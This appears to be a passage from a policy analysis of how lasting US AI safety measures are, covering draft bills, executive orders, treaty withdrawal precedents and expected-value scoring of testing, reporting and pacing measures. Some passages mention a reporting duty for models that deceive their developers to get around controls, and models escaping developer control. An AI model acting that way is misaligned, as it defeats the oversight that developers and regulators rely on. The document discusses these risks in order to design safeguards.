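| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
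| Sponsors | One Republican, one Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | Democrat |
| Regulator | CAISI, within Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | New regulator in Commerce |
| Who examines models or safety plans | Licensed private auditors | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
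| Power to block a model | None, though courts could issue injunctions against violations | Yes | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |
| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
| Start | Funding from 2027; CAISI must license auditors first | July version: main rules due within 180 days | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Commerce must first build a licensing system |
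| What a hostile administration could switch off | CAISI's funding and the licensing of auditors | New rules and blocking orders | Safety standards, testing and blocking orders | Penalties for releasing a model without approval |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest. Under it, government testers would examine models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight of their research. In effect, CAISI could prohibit fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and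 that the bill would be a "floor" for state law.

Other bills are narrower. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. A president could more easily accept this monitoring duty, and it would at least give CAISI a task that a commerce secretary could not cancel.

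### Designing for an unwilling president

Under the FRONTIER and SAFE proposals, a model can go ahead unless an official blocks it, so a Commerce Secretary who opposed the law could defeat much of it by doing nothing. In the July FRONTIER Act, an auditor's warning went to the Secretary only "for consideration". The boldest section of the SAFE draft has the same weakness, because it would allow but not require CAISI to limit the growth of capabilities.

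Schiff's licensing system reverses the default, because developers cannot lawfully release a model until officials approve it. Developers would therefore press the government to keep the office staffed. A hostile administration could still approve every application, but it would be on record as having made each decision. It could also announce that it would not punish unlicensed releases. Trump used an order to suspend the TikTok ban, which had also taken effect automatically. Licensing could also let an administration delay a company's application for political reasons.

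Letting people outside the executive branch enforce the law would do more to solve this problem. Under the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could seek penalties or injunctions against developers who broke the rules. A president could tell the Justice Department to ignore the law but could not tell California's attorney general to do so. The SAFE draft's liability rule might work similarly if injured people can sue. These methods work best for clear duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an accident. A state attorney general cannot write a missing federal standard or run a classified test.

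The thresholds also need protection. The July bill would have let the new under secretary raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds above which the bill's duties applied. Officials would have had to keep developers who posed catastrophic risks covered by the law, and a court could have reviewed a change that exempted them. But the Commerce Secretary would have appointed the under secretary without a Senate vote, so an administration could have quickly filled the post with someone who favored reading the law as narrowly as possible.

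### What the midterms changed

Congress passed little AI legislation before the November 2026 elections. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. A separate Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

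Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs, decide which bills reach the floor and be able to issue subpoenas. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and the new year. The current Republican Congress could still do that in December, but it has only weeks left.

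Every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only a month before that deadline, and he and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. They can use the time to find Republican partners, whom they will need to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so dozens of Republicans would have to oppose him. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, on the defense bill that contained the AI Initiative Act. Democrats could attach AI provisions to another defense or spending bill that Trump would find hard to reject, but he could refuse to sign it unless Congress removed those provisions.

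The president's position is hard to predict. Lau and colleagues note that he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September, then signed the accord with AI companies within weeks. His administration has also asserted power over individual models without clear authority from Congress. The MONITOR Act would put a similar power into law, with procedures limiting its use, and he may prefer the freedom he has now.

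Trump's support would matter even after an AI law passed, because his administration will carry out any such law until January 2029. It would write the first standards, hire the first evaluators and decide whether to bring the first cases. If Congress overrode his veto, those tasks would fall to officials whose president had just tried to stop the law. A weaker bill that he signed might produce a working regulator sooner, and Republican votes for it would make repeal less likely after 2028. Sponsors who accept a weaker bill will have to decide which duties they can leave to his officials and which need an enforcer he does not control.

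## Treaties and international declarations

US law has little power over a company in Hangzhou that trains a dangerous model for customers outside the United States. To restrain such companies, the United States needs promises from other governments, which will want promises in return. US promises may not last even if they are made in a treaty, which many people consider the most lasting promise a country can make. Since 2001, presidents have withdrawn from three arms control treaties that the Senate had approved, and nobody was able to stop them.

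### Four routes to a promise

The Constitution describes only one way for the United States to make an international agreement, the treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but nothing forces the Senate to vote. In *Treaties' End*, Oona Hathaway (2008) counted 48 treaties pending in the Senate, the oldest since 1949. Even after the Senate consents, the president can decline to ratify. To leave a treaty, a president sends notice to the other parties under its exit clause. Lawyers dispute whether Congress must agree, but presidents have usually acted alone since the early twentieth century.

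Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary statute. It approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way after negotiations ended, but more often it authorizes the president in advance and in broad terms. A president withdraws from such an agreement by the same kind of notice, although the argument that Congress must consent to the withdrawal is stronger because the agreement rests on a statute.

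Agreements that rest on the president's authority alone make up only 5% or 6% of the total, according to studies cited in Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. The next president can end such an agreement without consulting anyone in the US, though its text may require notice to the other side.

The last route is a nonbinding political declaration, the form most international promises on AI have taken so far. A president can renounce such a declaration in a speech or stop following it without saying anything. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

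Congress has at least made these promises easier to see. A 2022 amendment requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of executive agreements and important nonbinding instruments every month, and to explain the legal authority for each. The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also demand the text of a nonbinding instrument. But the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes an exemption for nonbinding instruments made under military or intelligence authorities. The National Security Agency, which now runs the classified test of frontier models, could probably reach an understanding with a foreign counterpart without it appearing in these reports.

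### Why courts have not stopped a president

In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognize the government in Beijing and end the US defense treaty with Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. He did not seek the Senate's approval, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. An appeals court ruled that Carter had acted within his powers, but in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw out that ruling and ordered the case dismissed.

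The justices disagreed on the reason. Four of them called the dispute a "political question", which the president and Congress had to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought a court could decide such a case, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. The Dispatch notes that his opinion left room for later challenges.

The next challenge also failed. In 2002, 32 members of the House sued over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defenses against nuclear missiles. The judge ruled that the case raised a political question and that the members lacked standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, because any injury was to Congress as an institution. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, and in the meantime each withdrawal has taken effect.

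### The NATO statute

In December 2023 Congress did what Powell had described by passing Section 1250A of the annual defense law. It forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law. It also bars the use of federal money for a withdrawal. Senator Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, was one of the original sponsors. According to Lawfare, the drafters wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position in court.

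The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes Section 1250A as apparently the first statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. The statute should make judges less willing to treat a dispute over withdrawal as a political question that courts can't decide. In a 2012 case about the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, the Supreme Court held that courts should decide whether a statute unlawfully restricts the president's powers. A president who left NATO in defiance of Section 1250A would also be acting against the will of Congress, and under Justice Jackson's 1952 test, presidential power is weakest in that situation.

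A challenger would still need standing to sue, which the Congressional Research Service considers the greater obstacle. A court might also side with the president. In 2020, Justice Department lawyers wrote that only the president has the power to leave treaties, so Congress cannot restrict it. Supporters of presidential power compare leaving a treaty to dismissing an official, since the Senate consents to both treaties and appointments. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, which widened the president's power to dismiss officials, probably makes that comparison more useful to them.

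Congress had already tried a milder restriction with a 2019 law that required the president to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. Trump gave notice in 2020 without waiting the 120 days and faced no legal penalty. The Justice Department wrote its opinion to defend his decision.

A president who obeyed the statute restricting withdrawal from NATO could still weaken the alliance. The treaty lets each member decide what help is necessary when another is attacked, so the United States could remain a member and send very little. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it let each government decide what counted as adequate oversight of its own developers.

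### Do treaties last?

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) made the first systematic count of treaty exits. Between 1945 and 2004, governments ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one, and 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War had done so.

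Presidents have revoked about a quarter of the executive orders issued since 1937, but that figure is not directly comparable to Helfer's. He counted exits by every country, gave an exit from an obsolete labor convention the same weight as one from an arms treaty, and left out treaties without an exit clause. His count is good evidence that exits are uncommon in general, but it is a weak basis for predicting how an American president would treat a controversial treaty.

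Hathaway argued that an agreement approved by statute is a more reliable American commitment than a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate. Courts can normally enforce such an agreement immediately because it is already federal law, whereas many treaties have no domestic effect until Congress passes a further statute. A president also has a weaker claim to end the agreement alone.

Nyarko, by contrast, found that treaties last longer than executive agreements. He examined 7,966 US treaties and executive agreements listed by the State Department from 1982 to 2012. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of going out of force during the period if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained when he controlled for the subject, the president and the partner country. His data did not distinguish executive agreements approved by Congress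 from those the president had made alone. To account for this, he excluded the shortest-lived tenth of the executive agreements, assuming the president had made all of those alone, and still found that treaties lasted longer.

This does not mean that a treaty is harder to leave. Winning 67 votes in the Senate takes time and favors, and few presidents would go through that for a promise they expected to break. Treaties therefore tend to contain promises that both parties already support. Nyarko found a slightly larger gap when presidents had less support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, though he called the evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, the work of winning the votes might help a disputed AI promise last much more than the treaty form itself, which would add little.

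Recent events also weaken Hathaway's argument about withdrawal. Congress approved US membership of the World Health Organization by joint resolution in 1948. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, Biden cancelled it in 2021, and Trump restarted the withdrawal in January 2025. It took effect a year later without a vote in Congress. The 1948 resolution reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, which helped the president's case, but it did not specify who could exercise that right.

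Agreements approved by statute may be easier to rejoin than treaties approved by the Senate. The United States left the International Labor Organization in 1977, and the president rejoined in 1980 without a new vote. According to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties*, no president has re-entered a treaty that originally went through the Senate.

### Five agreements and how they ended

| Agreement | Legal form | Notice needed to leave | Reason for the US exit | What remained |
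|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement, with no Senate vote | One year, and no notice in the first three years | Trump called it unfair and costly to the US economy | Other members stayed; the US rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | None | Trump objected that key limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles | Other parties stayed; Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them |
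| INF Treaty, 1987, on medium-range missiles | Treaty; Senate vote of 93 to 5 | Six months | A Russian missile that broke the limits; China was not a member | The 2,692 missiles already destroyed; no limits on new ones |
| Open Skies, 1992, on observation flights | Treaty approved by the Senate | Six months | Russian restrictions on flights | Russia left in 2021; the other members continued |
| New START, 2010, on long-range nuclear weapons | Treaty; Senate vote of 71 to 26 | Three months, never used | None; it expired in February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better treaty | No binding limits on either country's long-range weapons |

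The Iran deal had the weakest legal form, and Trump ended US participation in May 2018 with an announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) had concluded that no law prevented such a withdrawal if the deal was only a political commitment. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in the decision to leave even the Paris agreement and the Iran deal, but presidents have not accepted that view.

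The Senate had approved the INF and Open Skies treaties, but this delayed US withdrawal by only the six months' notice each treaty required. In both cases the administration accused Russia of violations, and any treaty is difficult to defend if one side is breaking it. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that presidents leave treaties at will. Under an AI treaty, accusations of cheating would be easier to make and harder to settle, because a government can count missiles from satellites more easily than it can tell what a data center is training.

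The exit clause of the Paris agreement delayed Trump more than the Senate's approval of the other two treaties did. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before his first election. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect one year after notice. Trump announced his decision to leave in June 2017, but the United States remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after the next election. Biden began the process of rejoining on his first day in office. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took only one year.

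The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that a president could leave the Paris Agreement faster by withdrawing from its parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Trump ordered that withdrawal in January 2026. A later president who wants to rejoin will have to decide whether the Senate's 1992 consent still counts, and has no precedent to follow.

New START could end without either country withdrawing, because its negotiators gave it a ten-year term with one possible extension of up to five years. Presidents Biden and Putin used that extension in 2021. Expiry dates help to persuade a doubtful Senate, but they also let a president end a treaty by waiting for its final term to run out.

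### What governments have promised on AI

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first major international statement on the dangers of frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. They recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose, and agreed to cooperate on research and meet again. The text required no specific action, so Trump had nothing to revoke. His administration declined to sign the declaration issued at the Paris summit in February 2025.

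At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made more specific promises, and others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen had published a framework by early 2025. Like the companies' 2023 promises to the White House, these commitments could not be cancelled by a president or enforced by a government. California and the European Union later required similar frameworks by law.

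A nonbinding promise can last if each side has its own reason to keep it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither military has an obvious interest in giving AI that control. A promise to slow AI research would be less likely to last, because each side would gain by breaking it.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.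 It takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Because the European Union is not a member state, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

The American signature was still in place in October, but the United States has no duty to apply the convention unless it ratifies it. A president can also renounce a signature, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

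US ratification of the convention would do little for the safety of frontier models. The convention contains no technical thresholds or inspections, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main principles directly to companies, and the European Union said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. A member can leave on about three months' notice.

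As of early December 2026, states do not appear to have begun formal negotiations on a binding agreement on frontier models. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for global action on AI. Governments have done more work on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Their experts have spent years in Geneva drafting elements of an agreement, but they work by consensus and have left open whether it would be binding.

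### What a treaty adds if a president can leave it

The notice period before withdrawal from a treaty gives the other members time to prepare, and is occasionally long enough for an election to take place. The departing country stays bound by the treaty until the period ends. Helfer (2010) adds in *Exiting Custom* that a country that leaves is still responsible for violations it committed as a member.

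A treaty can also give foreign inspectors a right of entry, which a political declaration normally does not. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments checked each other's declarations for nine years before the inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. An AI treaty could let inspectors count chips in large data centers or review the records of training runs. Their findings would remain useful for a while after a country left the treaty, but for a much shorter time than findings about missiles, because developers replace chips and models quickly.

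The most durable benefit may be the domestic law that a treaty requires. To carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made it a crime in 1998 for private individuals to possess chemical weapons. A president's withdrawal from the convention would not repeal that statute. If an AI treaty required each member to license very large training runs by statute, American developers would still need licenses after a president withdrew, unless Congress changed the law or officials stopped enforcing it.

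A country that leaves a treaty also loses some of its partners' trust. For the United States, this loss is hard to measure because other governments often have to keep dealing with it. Helfer's 2005 article describes the dilemma that exit creates for negotiators. If leaving is easy, more countries join and they promise more, because they can leave if the treaty goes badly. But each country also has less reason to invest in compliance, because any of the others may leave.

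### Negotiating before the next election

Doubt about whether the next president will keep an American commitment can weaken it before anyone signs it. In March 2015, during the nuclear talks with Iran, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal made without Congress. Trump withdrew from the deal three years later. When Biden tried to revive it, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which Biden had no legal means of giving.

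A simple calculation shows how this affects another government's choice. Suppose it gains G from an agreement to restrain its AI developers if the United States keeps its side, and loses L if the United States leaves after that government has already held its own developers back. If p is the chance that the United States stays, the agreement is worth joining when:

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L ÷ (G + L)

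With invented values of 10 for G and 15 for L, joining is worthwhile for the other government only if p is above 0.6. The illustrative executive order discussed earlier, with a 0.65 chance of surviving one inauguration and 0.42 of surviving two, would meet that threshold for an agreement that had to last through one inauguration but not for one that had to last through two. If a year's notice let the other government restart its own programs in time and cut L to 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.33, and the longer agreement would also be worth joining.

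A government that doubts the United States will keep its commitments can also ask for its benefits early. In an AI agreement, China might demand access to advanced chips before it limited any training, or offer only steps it could quickly reverse, such as a training pause that left its data centers intact. American negotiators would concede more in return for a weaker promise. They would also have to worry about whether China would comply, which this analysis does not consider.

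Negotiators can raise p by involving the other political party before the text is final. In 1985 the Senate set up a group of Republicans and Democrats to observe the arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Three years later the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and it stayed in force for 31 years under presidents of both parties.

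## How much weight a strategy can put on a revocable commitment

Negotiators can try to make an American promise last longer, but planners can also design a strategy that depends less on it. Some parts of a plan for safe AI deliver most of their benefit before a president can cancel them, while others deliver almost nothing unless they stay in force for years. Five questions help distinguish the two kinds.

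### Judging one part of a plan

1. How long must the measure last to do its job?
2. How many inaugurations fall within that time?
3. Who could end it, whether openly or by neglect?
4. What would remain afterwards?
5. What else in the plan would fail with it?

The number of inaugurations that occur during a measure depends on its start date as well as its length. A two-year measure that begins in December 2026 ends before the next inauguration, on 20 January 2029. If it began in December 2028 instead, that inauguration would occur within weeks. A ten-year measure that begins in December 2026 spans two inaugurations.

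A new administration can drop a commitment, but so can the officials who made it. Lutnick ended his export directive to Anthropic after 18 days. Any company whose cooperation a measure needs could also end it.

A rough formula combines the answers:

V = B + pF − (1 − p)R

V is the measure's expected value to the plan. B is the value that remains after revocation, F is the value that depends on the measure staying in force, and p is the chance that it lasts as long as the plan needs. R is the harm from having relied on the measure if it fails, for example because nobody built an alternative. V can be high despite a weak legal basis if B is large, but a measure with a large F and a large R needs a high p.

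### What outlasts a revocation

Published standards are the clearest example of work that can outlast a revoked order. NIST's guides on generative AI and secure software remained available after January 2025, and companies could keep using them without permission. Definitions can last too. Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 operations reappeared in state laws passed after Trump revoked the order. The federal draft of June 2026 largely follows the same definitions, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

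When a government closes its testing body, the staff can take what they know to a company, a state agency or a foreign institute. Test methods last only if someone has written them down where others can use them. The British institute's public software library would survive the institute's closure, but researchers outside government could not use the NSA's classified benchmark.

Company habits can also outlast the policy that encouraged them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts developers' White House commitments and their testing work with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a federal system. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way such habits spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports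 that rivals then become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence by itself because he runs one of the competitors, and a habit that spreads because it attracts staff may fade when it starts to reduce sales.

What survives a revocation loses value at different speeds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A test that challenges one generation of models may be too easy a year later, but the skill of designing new tests lasts longer. Much of the damage from a revocation therefore comes later, when nobody replaces what has gone out of date.

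Other benefits stop on the day the authority behind them ends. Officials lose their access to unreleased models, their current information about training runs and their power to block a release. Each company also loses its assurance that its rivals face the same limits.

### A model-testing agreement

Testing one model takes weeks, so an inauguration is unlikely to interrupt it. The program has to cover every new frontier model, but even two years of testing leave experienced staff and results to compare later models against. The developer or the Commerce Secretary can end the agreement, and the White House can obstruct it with a request, as Britain's institute discovered in September 2026.

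How much remains after a commitment is revoked depends heavily on what the testers can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators had unusually deep access and could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. They were allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, but a later evaluator cannot build on the redacted evidence.

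No outsider checks the NSA director's decisions about which models are covered by government testing under Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers' money. Using them would also spread the expertise across several institutions, making it less likely to disappear if a president closed one office. But the centers work under Defense Department contracts, and a later secretary could give them other work.

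A strategy can reasonably base a testing program on an agreement or an executive order, provided the testers publish their methods and train more people than they immediately need. It should not depend on the government having tested any particular model in 2030.

### A reporting duty

A duty to report large training runs and serious accidents has to last as long as companies keep building models that could be dangerous. Over the ten years from December 2026, that means lasting through at least two presidential inaugurations. A gap in reporting is harmful because earlier reports don't cover newer models. If the duty rests on an executive order, a president can revoke the order, or officials can stop asking for reports.

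Some benefits of a duty to report incidents would outlast its revocation. A company that has learned to track its incidents may keep doing so for its own reasons, and researchers can use old reports to study how accidents happen. But other safeguards that rely on the reports would fail. An official cannot suspend a dangerous model without hearing about it, so a gap in reporting can leave an emergency power in force but unusable.

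Sending incident reports to a second recipient would help. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive these reports alongside the new federal office, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). They would also receive the redacted results of developers' annual safety audits. California, for example, could still have received incident reports if federal officials stopped reading them. The bill also required reporting when a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders are unlikely to discover such deception themselves.

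A reporting duty therefore belongs in a statute. An executive order is useful for starting the reporting, because it lets officials learn which questions get informative answers. Commerce began doing this with its survey in January 2024.

### A limit on the pace of AI development

Some researchers and company leaders want to slow frontier AI so that safety research can catch up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A developer would promise not to cross each limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but identified three drawbacks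 to basing limits on loss.

Such a limit may need to last many years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes a slowdown that long is necessary to make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the American lead over China is much shorter, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. On that view, the limit would have to survive at least two US presidential inaugurations, and China would have to remain in the agreement.

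A lapsed limit could leave the world little safer than before, because developers could keep buying chips and improving their methods while it applied, then use them all at once when it ended. The companies that had complied most carefully would have fallen furthest behind, and would be slow to trust a second limit. Safety research done in the meantime would remain, along with better ways to measure AI progress. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

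A short delay by one company avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone else keeping a promise. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter quoted below, notes that Anthropic has postponed a large training run until January 2027. No presidential inauguration falls within such a delay, but it doesn't slow competitors.

The table applies the formula to all three measures. The scores are invented, and each measure is worth 10 if it lasts as long as needed. The last two rows use the illustrative order discussed earlier, whose chance of survival was 0.65 across one inauguration and 0.42 across two.

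| | Testing agreement | Reporting duty | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, value that remains | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| F, value that needs continued force | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| R, harm from failed reliance | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| V if it must survive one inauguration | 8.3 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| V if it must survive two | 7.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

With these numbers, the limit on pace would do more harm than good if its chance of lasting fell below one in three. The formula undervalues measures that lapse late, since it counts no benefit from the seven years that a ten-year limit held before lapsing. But the ranking holds unless a lapsed limit leaves behind much more benefit than assumed in the scores.

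### What executive action is good for

Executive action is best suited to work that produces something lasting before the next president can stop it. A president can pay for tests, train evaluators, publish standards and find out which reports are worth collecting. Executive action also suits emergencies, when officials may need only a few weeks of authority. It can also give Congress a working institution to adopt. The June 2026 draft would have put CAISI into law, using text from an older bipartisan bill, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. Members could vote for a body that already had staff and agreements with five developers, which is easier than designing a new one.

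An executive order is a poor basis for a promise that other people must act on years later. It can also reduce the pressure for legislation, because legislators can tell voters that the government is already dealing with the problem. A president who means an order to be temporary can limit this danger by setting a date for sending Congress a bill.

### The case for flexibility

Durability is an advantage only if the rule is a good one. Order 14110's threshold shows how quickly a sensible rule can become outdated. In 2023, 10^26 operations was more than almost any developer had used to train a model. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. If Congress had put the order's threshold in a statute in 2023, the law would not have covered those models.

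Better methods explain much of this. In Kaplan's data, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's o3 also outscored GPT-4.5, by 149 to 137, despite a worse pretraining result. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data.

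A badly chosen limit can also make matters worse. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which brings alignment risks of its own. If that cap were in a statute, 41 senators could block its repeal, just as they could block the repeal of a good law.

Supporters of flexibility can also point to the speed of executive action, since Trump signed Order 14409 about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A Congress writing a detailed law in 2025 might have concentrated on other dangers and left out autonomous hacking. Supporters can also argue on democratic grounds that voters who think a safety rule is too strict or too weak should be able to elect a government that will change it, and that this government will usually know more about AI than the one that wrote the rule.

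The threshold example needs qualification because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, and the largest may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He also guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods available since then get about three times as much from each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, right around the threshold. A law like the July FRONTIER Act would still cover a company as a developer if its largest model exceeded the threshold, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the company's smaller models below the threshold, however capable they were.

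### Fixed duties and movable thresholds

Congress can pass a statute that fixes duties such as reporting accidents and submitting to audits, and lets an agency update the threshold that triggers them. The threshold could then change without leaving the duties to a president's discretion. Companies would know that the duties would last, even if they could not be sure which of their models would be covered in five years.

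The July bill would have let officials raise its thresholds, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no power to lower them. Kaplan's figures support only lowering them, which would therefore have required a new act of Congress. The drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that the law would not spread to them. A better design would let the agency lower the threshold through ordinary rulemaking but raise it only after finding, on published evidence, that the models this would exempt are safe.

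The July bill also set higher tiers of duties based on a company's spending, at $1 billion and $10 billion over three years. Spending is a useful second trigger because it does not fall when one training run becomes more efficient. But the bill applied to a company only once it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

Some senators have considered a standard without a numerical threshold. Under a draft described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a general duty cannot go out of date the way a threshold can, because what is reasonable changes with the technology. It would still have depended on a secretary willing to ask, and companies would have had less warning of what the government expected.

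Flexibility is therefore a strong argument against writing technical numbers into a statute, but a weak one against including a duty to report. Cheaper training will not remove the need to hear about a model that escapes its developer's control.

### The cost of delay

Statutes are slow even after Congress passes them. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect after 18 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the growth in the length of task that AI can complete over that period would be:

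18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2^5 = 32

Public models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 27 hours, succeeding half the time, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If the trend held, that length would grow 32-fold in 18 months, to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress needed another six months to pass the bill, the length would grow by a factor of about 100 over the full two years.

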